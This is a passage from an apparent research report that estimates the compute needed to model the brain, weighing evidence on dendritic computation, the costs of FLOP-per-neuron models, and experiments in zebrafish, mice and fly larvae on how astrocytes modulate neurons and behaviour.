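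Calcium imaging can also make branches look more independent than they are, because two branches with nearly the same voltage can have quite different calcium signals. Wong-Campos and colleagues explain that a small difference in voltage can cause a large difference in how much calcium enters, and that calcium spreads through a dendrite about 100,000 times more slowly than voltage.

The disagreement between the rat study and the mouse layer 2/3 study is harder to explain, because voltage imaging can detect fast spikes. The rat dendrites fired 12.8 spikes a second, or 768 a minute. Even if two spikes a second came from the soma, the other 648 a minute would be about 200 times the rate of local events in the mouse cells. The mice were sitting quietly, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the rat dendrites also fired often in deep sleep. Other possible explanations include differences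 between species, cell types or parts of the dendrite, and an effect of the tetrode itself. The mouse study is the better guide to independence because it recorded the dendrites and soma of the same cells, though it covered only nine neurons.

Learning may explain why the CA3 cells showed more independence than the cortical ones. None of the three mouse cortex studies required the animals to learn a new task, and the activity of the CA3 dendrites also matched that of their somas when nothing had changed. In *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026), Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues used calcium imaging on the same type of cell and also found that dendrites were generally active at the same time as the soma, although the match weakened with distance from the soma.

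We don't know whether layer 5 dendrites would act independently of their somas during learning. Francioni and colleagues mention an earlier study of the motor cortex that linked calcium signals in individual branches to particular movements. But that study labelled many neurons close together, which makes it harder to tell which cell a branch belongs to. Other studies of the motor cortex found signals that spread throughout the tuft.

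### A simple model that predicts most activity

If dendrites usually follow the soma, simple models should predict neuronal activity well. In *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity* (2025), Yale physicist Lynn reports that such models do so across several brain regions and species. Scientific Frontline's 90% figure probably comes from this research, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

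Lynn's approach predicts whether a neuron is active from the activity of other neurons in the same recording. For inputs that are either on or off, the model is essentially a point neuron with a soft threshold that turns the weighted sum of the inputs into the probability that the neuron is active.

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) reports as its main results that the model explains more than 90% of output entropy in mouse recordings and 62% in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Output entropy is the uncertainty about whether a neuron is active before we know anything about the others. The model needs relatively few recorded neurons to explain this much. The unexplained part could come from interacting inputs, but also from earlier activity, unrecorded neurons or chance.

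Dehghani, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that such models are useful but argues that we can't use them to learn how a neuron works inside. He compares the problem to measuring a coastline, where a shorter ruler gives a greater length because it follows more of the bays. Similarly, recording whole neurons may miss the steps between a synapse and the soma.

He illustrates this with an imaginary neuron with two branches of three synapses each. Every synapse is active half the time. The neuron has a 6% baseline chance of firing, and each branch adds 40 percentage points if all three of its synapses are active. Two active synapses on a branch add nothing, so the neuron depends on combinations of inputs.

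Dehghani then calculates what an observer would find as the measurements become less detailed. At the middle level, the observer sees a total for each branch but can't tell two active synapses from three. At the last level, the observer sees only the average of the two branches, as a stand-in for the soma's voltage. A direct model adds up separate effects, with no interactions between them.

| What the observer sees | Information about firing (bits) | Share of that information a direct model captures | Share of total uncertainty a direct model explains |
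|---|---|---|---|
| Six synapses | 0.157 | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| Two branches | 0.029 | 96.1% | 4.3% |
| Soma | 0.024 | 100% | 3.7% |

The neuron seems to get simpler as the measurements get coarser, although the neuron itself hasn't changed. Firing depends on whether two or three synapses are active, and a measurement that groups these cases together loses that distinction. A direct model can easily describe what remains, but 85% of the original information is gone. The last row has to be 100% because a single variable has nothing to interact with.

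However, Lynn's result is a share of total uncertainty, the measure in the last column. In Dehghani's example, that share falls to 3.7%, far below Lynn's 90%. A model that explains 90% of the total uncertainty leaves at most 10% unexplained, however coarse the recording is. Dehghani says his figures are not meant to model Lynn's data, and his example doesn't show how hidden dendritic steps could coexist with such a high score.

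Another of his examples, which comes closer, has three linked variables, each with two possible values. No two of them are correlated, but the three together share 0.823 bits of information. If an observer replaces two of them with one variable that records whether they are equal, the three-way pattern looks like an ordinary relationship between two variables that share all 0.823 bits.

The same thing could happen in a recording of neurons. Suppose that neurons C and D both receive inputs A and B, and each uses its dendrites to compute exclusive-or. If A and B are each active at random half the time, a direct model given only A and B can't predict C at all. But if a researcher recorded all four neurons, a direct model would explain 100% of the uncertainty about C, because D's output always matches C's. Dehghani doesn't give this example, but it fits his warning that Lynn's weights describe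 statistical relationships between recorded cells that may not be connected by synapses.

### Is a good coarse model good enough?

To estimate how much computation is sufficient, a forecaster needs only a model whose output is close enough for the brain's tasks, even if the model gets the mechanism wrong. Dehghani's argument alone is therefore no reason to raise a compute estimate. He also accepts that dendrites might be nearly additive under the conditions in which an animal normally uses them.

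But predicting a neuron from its neighbours is easier than replacing it. In the example above, an engineer could predict C from D and D from C. If both predictions replaced the real neurons, neither replacement would respond to A and B, and the network would lose the exclusive-or. Computing it would take only a few more point neurons in this case, but the engineer could not tell from the 100% score that they were needed.

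A more informative test for compute estimates would be to predict each cell's output from the signals that reach its synapses, then check whether a network of such models could still do the task. Lynn's method instead uses the simultaneous activity of whichever cells the researchers recorded. His result is reasonable evidence that much of the brain's activity is simple or redundant at the level of whole neurons, but weaker evidence that a point neuron could replace each cell.

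A model can also fit well on average but fail when conditions change. Activity in the CA3 dendrites mostly matched activity in their somas in familiar environments, but the two differed more when the mice had something new to learn. A model fitted mainly to familiar conditions could score highly and still miss this difference. A score based on current activity also would not measure how well the model predicts changes in a cell's synapses.

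That omission could matter, because local events may affect learning without making the cell fire. In unpublished simulations of rat cortex that Mesa describes, synapses near the soma needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with spikes to strengthen, while distant synapses could strengthen without any spike if enough of them were active together. If living neurons follow similar rules, a model that learns as they do might have to track the voltage in separate parts of the dendrite, even if it could predict the next spike without doing so.

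For now, forecasters have fairly good reason to use a simple model for most moment-to-moment firing, at least in the cortical cells that researchers have recorded. The case for a more detailed model is stronger for learning, which Carlsmith considered one of the most uncertain parts of his compute estimate.

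## How much do dendrites add to the brain's compute estimate?

If a brain model has to include separate dendritic branches, the compute it needs could increase by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of more than a million. Much of that range comes from how often the model has to update each branch.

### A tree limits the cost of each pass

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of Anthropic, suggested why dendrites might increase the estimate only slightly. In Carlsmith's account of the argument, many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up some of a neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the total. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each input has only one route to the soma, and there can't be more nonlinear steps than inputs.

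Carlsmith leaves out the formal proof, but the idea is simple. If every step combines at least two signals into one, each step reduces the number of signals by at least one, so 1,000 inputs allow at most 999 steps.

His example is a neuron with 1,000 inputs, where each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear rule takes 10. The first two rows below are his, and the others are illustrations that use the same FLOPs per operation.

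| Model | Additions | Nonlinear rules | Total FLOP | Multiple of point neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 1 |
| Ten subunits with 100 inputs each | 1,010 | 11 | 1,120 | 1.1 |
| A nonlinear rule wherever two signals meet | 999 | 999 | 10,989 | 11 |
| Ten subunits that each receive all 1,000 inputs | 10,010 | 11 | 10,120 | 10 |
| 1,000 subunits that each receive all 1,000 inputs | 1,001,000 | 1,001 | 1,011,010 | 1,001 |

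Ten subunits add only 11% to the compute required, and even the most elaborate tree stays within Carlsmith's ceiling of about 11 times. The compute could grow much faster if every subunit received every input, but a dendrite can't be wired that way. The convolutional network that imitated a layer 5 cell had no such limit on its wiring, which is one reason it needed so much compute.

Ten FLOP is also a high estimate for some nonlinear rules. Christiano thinks setting negative values to zero, for example, takes less than one FLOP. At one FLOP per rule, the most elaborate tree would take 1,998 FLOP, only about twice as many as the point neuron.

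The argument depends on each nonlinear step taking little compute and on signals flowing towards the soma. Spikes that travel back up the dendrites complicate the argument, although the structure of the dendritic tree still limits how branches can affect one another.

Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed were sympathetic to the argument, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was not persuaded by the fact that modelling dendrites as small multilayer networks takes little compute. He noted that NMDA receptors act for a long time, which makes the relation between a neuron's input and output more complex. He also thought it was not obvious that even detailed models with many compartments capture everything a neuron does.

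Receptors with long-lasting effects need not add much compute, because a model can store a fading trace for each subunit and update it with one or two operations. Druckmann's other doubt is harder to answer. Amodei's argument limits how much compute is needed for models that add inputs and apply nonlinear rules, but it isn't evidence that such models are good enough.

### Paying by the spike or by the millisecond

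The upper limit of 11 applies when a model processes all of a neuron's inputs on every pass. The spike-count estimate includes compute for a synapse only when a spike arrives, and most synapses receive no spike in any given millisecond.

If each of a neuron's 1,000 synapses receives one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives each millisecond. At one FLOP per spike, the synapses require 1,000 FLOP/s. A model that recalculates 100 subunits of the neuron every millisecond makes 100,000 updates a second. Carlsmith warns that 100 or 1,000 subunits could therefore multiply the estimate by 100 or 1,000.

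The table shows this calculation for the same neuron, excluding the FLOPs needed to determine whether the soma fires. An update takes either 1 FLOP or 11, and 11 is enough for one nonlinear rule and one addition at the soma.

| Subunits and updates | FLOP/s at 1 FLOP per update | FLOP/s at 11 FLOP per update |
|---|---|---|
| No subunits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 subunits, every millisecond | 11,000 | 111,000 |
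| 100 subunits, every millisecond | 101,000 | 1,101,000 |
| 1,000 subunits, every millisecond | 1,001,000 | 11,001,000 |
| Any number, only when a spike arrives | 2,000 | 12,000 |

The two estimates agree on total compute, although 1,000 subunits at 11 FLOP per update multiply the point neuron's compute by 11,001 and Amodei's argument caps the multiple at 11. The most elaborate tree in that argument takes 10,989 FLOP per pass, or about 1.1e7 FLOP/s at one pass per millisecond. Its multiple is much smaller because the compute for its point neuron already includes all 1,000 synapses on every pass, even the silent ones.

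Updating a subunit only when it receives a spike removes almost all of the increase. With 100 subunits, the cost falls from 1,101,000 FLOP/s to 12,000. In general, this method reduces the number of subunit updates by a factor of

1,000 × subunits ÷ (synapses × spikes per second at each synapse)

For 100 subunits and 1,000 synapses at one spike a second, the factor is 100. With 10,000 synapses, it is 10. At the older estimate of 100 spikes a second, there would be no saving even with 1,000 synapses.

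This shortcut works only if a subunit changes simply enough between spikes that the model can calculate the whole change when the next spike arrives. For example, if the voltage decays exponentially, the model can calculate how much remains after any interval. If the exponential takes 10 FLOP and a multiplication takes 1, the total rises to 23 FLOP per arriving spike, or 23,000 FLOP/s.

A dendritic spike breaks this assumption because it can keep changing the voltage for tens of milliseconds without any new input. A spike returning from the soma can also affect many branches at once. A model could handle both by updating branches every millisecond during these events and not updating them the rest of the time.

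How much compute this saves depends on how common the events are. In the mouse layer 2/3 cells that Wong-Campos and colleagues recorded, local events and returning spikes together occurred about 80 times a minute. If each event required 50 milliseconds of close tracking, a neuron with 100 subunits would need about 96,000 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what constant updates would need. Moore and colleagues found 12.8 dendritic spikes a second in moving rats. At that rate, the neuron would need about 727,000 FLOP/s, and most of the saving would disappear. However, the rats' spikes were brief and might not need 50 milliseconds of tracking.

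The shortcut also assumes that branches affect one another only at the soma. If voltage spreads between them, each arriving spike may require several updates. Learning could require more updates too, if changes at a synapse depend on exactly how the local voltage varies over time.

Today's chips are often inefficient at such irregular work, but Carlsmith sees this as an engineering problem. At least one large brain simulation, by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues in 2009, updated neurons at regular intervals but synapses only when spikes arrived.

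### Dendrites on the ladder of neuron models

Computing whether the soma fires takes additional FLOP. The table includes the neuron models from Carlsmith's budget and two illustrations that combine the Izhikevich model with dendritic subunits, at 11 FLOP per subunit per millisecond.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
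| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 1.3e15 |
| Izhikevich model with 5 subunits | 68 | 1 ms | 6.8e15 |
| Izhikevich model with 100 subunits | 1,113 | 1 ms | 1.1e17 |
| Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2e17 |

A model with 100 constantly updated subunits takes about as much compute as a Hodgkin-Huxley model with no dendrites. Carlsmith's high estimate of 1e17 FLOP/s for firing decisions is therefore enough to model fairly detailed dendrites, provided that the soma can be simple. He finds it plausible that the compute needed, including for dendrites, falls between that of the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models.

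About five subunits may be enough to model the computation in a neuron's dendrites. Baccus recalled estimates of about five from Bartlett Mel, one of the researchers who proposed the two-layer model of a pyramidal cell. Several other experts also expected a few extra subunits or compartments to be enough.

A program might not need to simulate a neuron's dendrites to reproduce what they compute. For example, locusts have a neuron that responds to approaching objects and helps them avoid collisions. Researchers think its dendrites and cell body carry out logarithms, multiplication and addition, which a computer can do directly without simulating the currents that produce them. But neurons this well understood may be unusually simple, so this one may not be a good guide to the cortex.

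Some experts expect neurons to do fairly simple calculations because they receive and send so little information. By a rough estimate, a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second. Carlsmith thinks this may be a good argument but can't turn it into a limit on FLOP/s, because a short input can require a huge calculation. For example, factoring one number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of roughly 900 years on a single processor core. Neurons don't seem to be factoring numbers, but a low rate of information doesn't by itself rule out complex processing.

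The length of the time step can matter as much as the choice of model. Sarpeshkar counts one millisecond of Hodgkin-Huxley calculation, or 1,200 FLOP, each time a neuron fires. At one spike a second, that is 1.2e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, a thousandth of the compute needed to run the same model continuously. Christiano similarly suggests that a model could collect inputs over several time steps and then calculate which spikes they would have produced.

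Other simulations need much shorter steps. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that, with standard methods, large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons reproduced the right patterns of synchrony only with very short steps, which can be as short as 0.001 milliseconds. Steps that short would take 1,000 times as much compute as one-millisecond steps. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps, and his simulated networks can recognise numbers and predict sequences. Very short steps may therefore be necessary for reproducing some of a network's behaviour but not for performing tasks like these.

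### Two older estimates that included dendrites

In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that simulating a human brain closely enough to reproduce a particular personality would take up to 1e19 calculations a second. He started with 1e11 neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and a reset time of five milliseconds, and calculated that about 1e16 signals pass through synapses each second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to cover the nonlinear interactions in dendrites.

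The high total comes as much from the assumed firing rate as from the dendrites. If each of Kurzweil's 1e14 synapses received 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, as in Carlsmith's estimate, the same 1,000 calculations per spike would give 1e16 to 1e17 calculations a second. Kurzweil also meant his original total as an upper limit on the compute needed for simulation. He got much lower totals, 1e14 and 1e15, by scaling up models of what particular brain regions do.

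Carlsmith also lists a 2015 estimate of about 1e21 FLOP/s by Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher. Dettmers compared each neuron to a small convolutional network and multiplied the number of inputs by the number of dendritic branches. For a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, he assumed 100,000 inputs and 1,000 dendrites with 10 branches each. He also counted five time steps for the inputs and five for the dendrites:

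100,000 × 5 × 1,000 × 10 × 5 = 2.5e10 operations per pass

If 100 million Purkinje cells each made 200 such passes a second, they would account for 5e20 operations, about half of the total.

Amodei's argument suggests that much of this multiplication is unnecessary. A synapse sits on one branch, so a model can add its signal there once instead of processing it separately for all 10,000 branches. With the FLOP counts per operation from the earlier example, 100,000 additions and 10,000 branch updates take about 210,000 FLOP. Even if the model repeated all of this 25 times to cover every pairing of time steps, it would need about 5 million FLOP per pass, one five-thousandth of Dettmers's figure.

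The brain's energy supply is another reason to doubt such a high total. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, and the brain can use at most about 2e20 of these molecules a second. To do the equivalent of 1e21 FLOP/s, it would have to get five FLOP from each molecule. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP, which would limit it to 2e19 FLOP/s. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it also counts against treating the convolutional network's 2e21 FLOP/s as a measure of what the brain does.

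Dettmers has since accepted several criticisms in replies to readers. One reader used the comparison with transistors to argue that modeling a neuron may take far more computation than the neuron itself performs. Dettmers agreed, but still thought there was a case for a computationally rich model. He also accepted that a neuron probably acts as a single filter rather than a set of filters, which he said would change his estimate. However, he stood by his broader conclusion that artificial networks were still far from matching the brain. Another reader calculated that storing intermediate results, instead of recomputing them, would reduce the total to 4.4e19.

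### Which multiplier fits the evidence?

As a baseline for comparing these possibilities, suppose that each neuron has 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second that takes one FLOP to process, and that the Izhikevich model determines when the neuron fires. This requires 14,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.4e15 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons, close to the 1e15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

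A multiplier between 1 and 5 seems best for ordinary firing. It fits the recordings in which dendrites were mostly active together with the soma, and it agrees with what many of Carlsmith's experts expected. A multiplier near 100 is possible if many branches need constant tracking, perhaps for learning. But applying it to every neuron, including the cerebellum's many small ones, would overstate the total. If only a fifth of neurons had 100 subunits each, the total would be about 2.3e16 FLOP/s, or 17 times the starting point.

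Carlsmith gives his own probabilities for the compute needed by a model that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain. He puts about 75% on 1e17 FLOP/s or less, 20% on 1e17 to 1e21 and 5% on more than 1e21. He takes the range above 1e17 seriously partly because dendrites may be more complex than he allowed for.

The multipliers below are illustrations based on the common starting point, and they apply to all 1e11 neurons.

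| Assumption about dendrites | Multiplier | Total FLOP/s | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point neuron captures what matters | 1 | 1.4e15 | Fairly well for ordinary firing in the cortex, less well for learning |
| Subunits matter, but need updates only when spikes arrive | 3 | 3.6e15 | Plausible if branches change simply between spikes, but dendritic spikes would add to the cost |
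| Each neuron needs about 5 subunits, updated every millisecond | 5 | 6.9e15 | Fairly well, mainly from expert judgement and the partial success of models with few compartments |
| Each arriving spike needs 1,000 calculations, as Kurzweil assumed | 70 | 1e17 | Weakly, because the figure is a round allowance for simulation |
| Each neuron needs 100 subunits, updated every millisecond | 80 | 1.1e17 | Mixed, because slices and cell models suggest many subunits but most recordings in living animals show less independence |
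| Each neuron needs the smallest ELM model, with synapses updated when spikes arrive | 360 | 5e17 | Well as a way to imitate one simulated rat cell, weakly as a requirement for the brain's tasks |
| Each neuron needs 1,000 subunits, updated every millisecond | 800 | 1.1e18 | Weakly, because this is the most a tree with 1,000 inputs allows and not a number anyone has observed |
| Each neuron needs the seven-layer convolutional network | 1.4 million | 2e21 | Very weakly, because a much cheaper model imitates the same cell equally well |

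## What do astrocytes contribute to brain activity and behaviour?

Carlsmith assumed that signals from glia would add little to his estimate, and astrocytes are the glia most likely to prove that wrong. How much they matter to the estimate depends on what they do:

- **Support** means keeping neurons alive and able to signal, for example by supplying fuel and clearing away used transmitter. A computer model doesn't run out of fuel, so it can usually leave support out.
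- **Slow adjustment** means making whole groups of neurons more or less active over seconds or minutes. A model could represent this with a few slowly changing numbers.
- **Detailed processing** means responding to particular patterns of activity at particular synapses and sending specific signals back. A model might then have to follow many separate places inside each astrocyte.

Researchers agree that astrocytes support neurons. Experiments since 2019 provide strong evidence that astrocytes also adjust brain activity slowly. There is less evidence that they do detailed processing, and it is more contested.

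### From synapse to astrocyte and back

Neuroscientists call a synapse with an astrocyte's branch around it a tripartite synapse, because it has three parts: the tip of the sending neuron's axon, the receiving neuron and the branch. Each astrocyte has its own territory, which overlaps little with its neighbours'. *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one territory contains about 100,000 synapses. In the human brain, a territory may contain up to 2 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026).

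A signal typically passes through an astrocyte in four steps:

1. A chemical binds to receptors on the astrocyte. It may be a transmitter from a nearby synapse, such as glutamate. It may also be noradrenaline (or norepinephrine), which certain neurons in the brainstem release over wide areas when an animal is alert or startled.
2. Calcium rises inside the astrocyte. Many receptors cause this by producing a messenger molecule called IP3, which opens calcium stores within the cell. Calcium can also enter from outside. The rise may stay in one fine branch or spread through the whole cell.
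3. The astrocyte changes the fluid around the neurons. It may release a transmitter, or it may release the energy molecule ATP, which enzymes outside the cell quickly convert to adenosine. It may also change how fast it takes up glutamate or potassium ions.
4. Nearby neurons respond to the change by becoming easier or harder to excite, or by releasing more or less transmitter.

The clearest example of how astrocytes support neurons is their uptake of glutamate. *ASTROGLIA*, a review of these cells, explains that astrocytes absorb glutamate within milliseconds of its release. They convert it to glutamine and pass it back to the neurons for reuse. Without this uptake, glutamate would build up and could overexcite neurons to the point of damage.

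The support astrocytes give neurons can also depend on what the animal is doing. Another review, *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, describes how noradrenaline makes astrocytes in the hippocampus release lactate, which helps to fuel neurons while memories form. An animal without this lactate might remember less, but a machine that performed the same calculations as the hippocampus would not need it.

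Because neurons rely on astrocytes in these ways, damaging an astrocyte can change behaviour even if the cell processes no information. *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* sets out a stricter test, in which researchers record calcium in the astrocytes of an awake, behaving animal, reduce the calcium signal by deleting one part of the signalling pathway only in astrocytes, and check whether this changes the neurons' activity or the animal's behaviour.

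### How a zebrafish gives up

Young zebrafish hold their place in a current by swimming in the direction their surroundings appear to move. In 2019, Mu and colleagues used this behaviour to study what makes a fish give up.

*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the set-up from the same laboratory. A gel holds the fish still but leaves its tail free, and a camera tracks the tail. Stripes drift across the floor beneath the fish. Under normal conditions, each swim makes the stripes slide backwards, as if the fish had moved forwards. In the futile condition, swimming has no effect on the stripes. The fish swims harder at first, then typically gives up after about 20 seconds, stays still for a while and later tries again.

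During these failed attempts, a group of hindbrain neurons releases noradrenaline. Calcium then builds up in the fish's radial astroglia, which are similar to mammalian astrocytes. The build-up roughly matches the number of failed attempts, so the astroglia seem to add up evidence that swimming is useless.

Two opposite manipulations suggest that the astroglia cause the fish to give up. The fish kept swimming when Ahrens's team disabled these cells with a laser, and stopped at once when the team activated them. The first result alone could have come from neurons losing the astroglia's support, but the second is hard to explain that way.

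An invented example shows how little a model would need to reproduce this behaviour. Suppose each failed swim adds 1 to a running total, and between swims the total decays:

new total = old total × exp(−t/30) + 1

where t is the number of seconds since the last failed swim. The fish gives up when the total passes 15.

| Time between failed swims | Highest total the fish could reach | When it gives up |
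|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30.5 | At the 21st swim, 20 seconds after the first |
| 2 seconds | 15.5 | At the 52nd swim, 102 seconds after the first |
| 3 seconds | 10.5 | Never |

The fish would ignore occasional failures but respond to a steady run of them. This requires a memory that lasts tens of seconds, which a single spike can't provide, but the memory needs to hold only one number. A network of neurons could also store that number. The experiments only suggest that the fish uses astroglia to do it.

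Chen and colleagues then traced how the astroglia stop the fish. They interfered with each link in the chain:

| Link | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline acts on astroglia | A drug that blocks α1 receptors, one type of noradrenaline receptor | Fish were less likely to give up but still swam harder at first |
| Calcium makes astroglia release ATP | A pump, added only to astroglia, that removes calcium from the cell | Less ATP outside the cells and shorter passive spells |
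| ATP leads to giving up | Ultraviolet light that frees ATP from an inactive form | Fish gave up sooner than fish exposed to the light alone |
| Enzymes convert ATP to adenosine | A drug that blocks the last enzyme in the conversion | Fish spent less time passive |
| Adenosine acts on neurons | A drug that blocks A2B receptors, one type of adenosine receptor | Fish spent less time passive |

The calcium pump is the most important of these interventions, because most of the drugs could also act on neurons. Fish with the pump otherwise behaved much like their siblings, and their astroglia still produced small local calcium signals, so general ill health is an unlikely explanation. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues silenced the neurons and activated the astroglia directly. ATP still rose, which suggests it came from the astroglia. Some of the comparisons were small. The test of the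 pump's effect on ATP, for instance, used five fish with the pump and four without.

Adenosine seems to stop the fish by exciting hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, weakened and shortened these neurons' response to failed swims but did not eliminate it, so either the dose blocked too few receptors or another signal also contributes.

Noradrenaline also has a faster effect that doesn't seem to involve calcium in the astroglia. Blocking its β receptors, a different set, removed much of the initial burst of effort. One release of noradrenaline can therefore make the fish try harder and, after a delay, give up. Neurons often do something similar within milliseconds, when a signal excites a circuit and also triggers inhibition that ends the excitation.

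This is good evidence for slow adjustment, because the astroglia respond across much of the hindbrain and change what the whole animal does. The same noradrenaline neurons also help fish respond to low oxygen, according to *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*. Destroying these neurons greatly reduced the astroglia's responses to low oxygen, and stimulating them for a minute changed swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does. Other neurons' responses also fell, so the experiment can't show how much of the behaviour depends on astroglia. But the results fit the idea that this is a general pathway for changing the animal's state rather than a circuit specific to detecting futile swimming.

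### Noradrenaline and synapses in the mouse

Neuroscientists have long known that noradrenaline weakens certain synapses, and most assumed it did so by binding to neurons. Lefton and colleagues tested that assumption in slices of mouse hippocampus and published their results in *Science* in 2025.

The average effect of a spike at a synapse is

average response = p × q

where p is the chance that the spike releases any transmitter and q is the average size of the response when it does. Noradrenaline lowered p and left q unchanged, so the change was in the sending neuron. This would seem to suggest that noradrenaline acts directly on the tip of the axon. But when Lefton and colleagues deleted the relevant receptor from neurons, noradrenaline weakened the synapses as much as before. When they deleted it from astrocytes instead, the effect disappeared.

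The deletions were incomplete, but this doesn't easily explain the difference between neurons and astrocytes. In neurons that had taken up the deletion tool, the amount of intact receptor gene fell by only 46%, so some of these neurons may have kept working receptors. But it fell even less in astrocytes, by 37%, and that was enough to abolish both their calcium response to noradrenaline and the effect on synapses.

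Lefton and colleagues also left the receptors in place and suppressed calcium in the astrocytes. One method reduced the calcium response to noradrenaline by 75%. Noradrenaline still weakened synapses by 4.8% on average, about a fifth of its normal effect. Two other methods gave similar results. The researchers think the remaining calcium response caused the remaining effect, but they accept that 20% to 30% of noradrenaline's effect could be a direct action on neurons. The receptor deletions make a direct action less likely.

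The rest of the pathway resembles the one in zebrafish. In mice that lacked the enzyme for the last step from ATP to adenosine, noradrenaline no longer weakened synapses, although adenosine still did. But at these mouse synapses, adenosine acts on A1 receptors and reduces transmitter release, while in the fish it acts mainly on A2B receptors and excites neurons that suppress swimming. Similar astrocyte signals can therefore have different effects depending on which receptors the local neurons carry.

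The simplest way to model the mouse result would be to multiply p by one shared factor at every synapse in an astrocyte's territory, and to change that factor slowly as noradrenaline rises and falls. The experiment gives this some support, because the size of the drop did not depend on the synapses' initial properties. But most of the recordings measured many synapses at once, so they could have missed differences between neighbouring synapses.

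The work also has limits as evidence about behaviour. The researchers used slices of brain tissue, blocked one of the main forms of inhibition, and in most experiments added noradrenaline to the surrounding fluid. When they used light to make the tissue's own noradrenaline fibres fire once a second, the effect was similar but modest.

In the fish, neurons start the process by releasing noradrenaline and finish it by suppressing swimming, and astrocytes are a necessary link between these two steps. This is a significant change from the older view, in which noradrenaline acted mainly on neurons. Quanta Magazine's headline describes astrocytes as "in charge", which is more than these experiments show.

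### A response that depends on arousal

The third of the 2025 *Science* papers suggests that astrocytes can do something more complicated than add up a signal and pass it on. In an earlier version of that paper, *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) studied astrocytes in the nerve cord of fly larvae, the equivalent of a spinal cord.

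Insects use octopamine and tyramine in place of noradrenaline. Guttenplan and colleagues silenced the neurons to see how astrocytes alone responded to different transmitters. At first, the astrocytes responded only to octopamine and tyramine. After a few minutes' exposure to tyramine, they also responded to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine and GABA.

The rise in calcium that tyramine causes does not explain why astrocytes start responding to the other transmitters. When researchers produced a similar rise through an artificial channel, the astrocytes still did not respond to them. For dopamine, tyramine seems to work by keeping more receptors on the cell's surface. It lowers the level of a messenger molecule called cyclic AMP, which stops the astrocyte from pulling its dopamine receptors inside. The response to glutamate and acetylcholine depends on some other mechanism, since lowering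 cyclic AMP alone did not produce it.

Opening the gate can reverse dopamine's effect on neurons. Normally, adding dopamine made the larva's dopamine-producing neurons less active. After the researchers opened the gate with a drug, dopamine made the same neurons much more active. The reversal did not happen when the astrocytes lacked one type of dopamine receptor.

The researchers turned larvae onto their backs to test whether this affected behaviour. Larvae whose astrocytes lacked the dopamine receptor crawled normally but took longer to right themselves. Larvae that kept more receptors on the surface of their astrocytes righted themselves faster. The normal crawling suggests that losing the receptor did not simply weaken the larvae, and the opposite effects of having fewer or more receptors strengthen the case that astrocytes were responsible.

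The experiment mostly supports slow adjustment, because the gate opened throughout the nerve cord in response to a general signal of arousal. But it shows that a single slowly changing total may not be enough to model an astrocyte. A model would need at least one variable for recent arousal and a rule that makes the response to dopamine depend on it.

Guttenplan and colleagues suggest that gates might also open in small parts of an astrocyte, which would let the cell respond to some circuits in its territory but not others. That would be a step towards detailed processing, but they could not test the idea because their experiments bathed the whole tissue in each transmitter.

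It is also unclear how far the result applies to mammals. Noradrenaline made cultured rat astrocytes respond to doses of dopamine that had been too weak to affect them. In mammals, noradrenaline may therefore raise astrocytes' sensitivity rather than switch their responses on and off. But astrocytes change which genes they use when grown in a dish, so they may behave differently in a brain.

A separate, earlier study from the same laboratory, led by Marc Freeman, gives some support to the basic pathway in flies. It found in 2016 that startling a fly larva releases octopamine and tyramine, which raise calcium in astrocytes and quieten dopamine neurons, probably through adenosine. The studies in fish and mice later found much the same sequence.

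### Do astrocytes release transmitters as neurons do?

Gliotransmission is the release by astrocytes of chemicals that act on neurons. These chemicals include ATP, but neuroscientists have argued longest about glutamate and D-serine, a molecule that helps NMDA receptors open. Neurons store transmitter in tiny sacs called vesicles and release it when calcium rises. If astrocytes do the same within a fraction of a second, they might be able to respond to a single synapse by changing that synapse, an ability that detailed processing would require.

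The argument goes back to 1989, when Steve Finkbeiner, a graduate student at Yale, added glutamate to cultured astrocytes and saw waves of calcium pass from cell to cell. By 1994, other researchers had reported that calcium in cultured astrocytes could activate neurons. Critics replied that these results were artefacts of growing cells in a dish.

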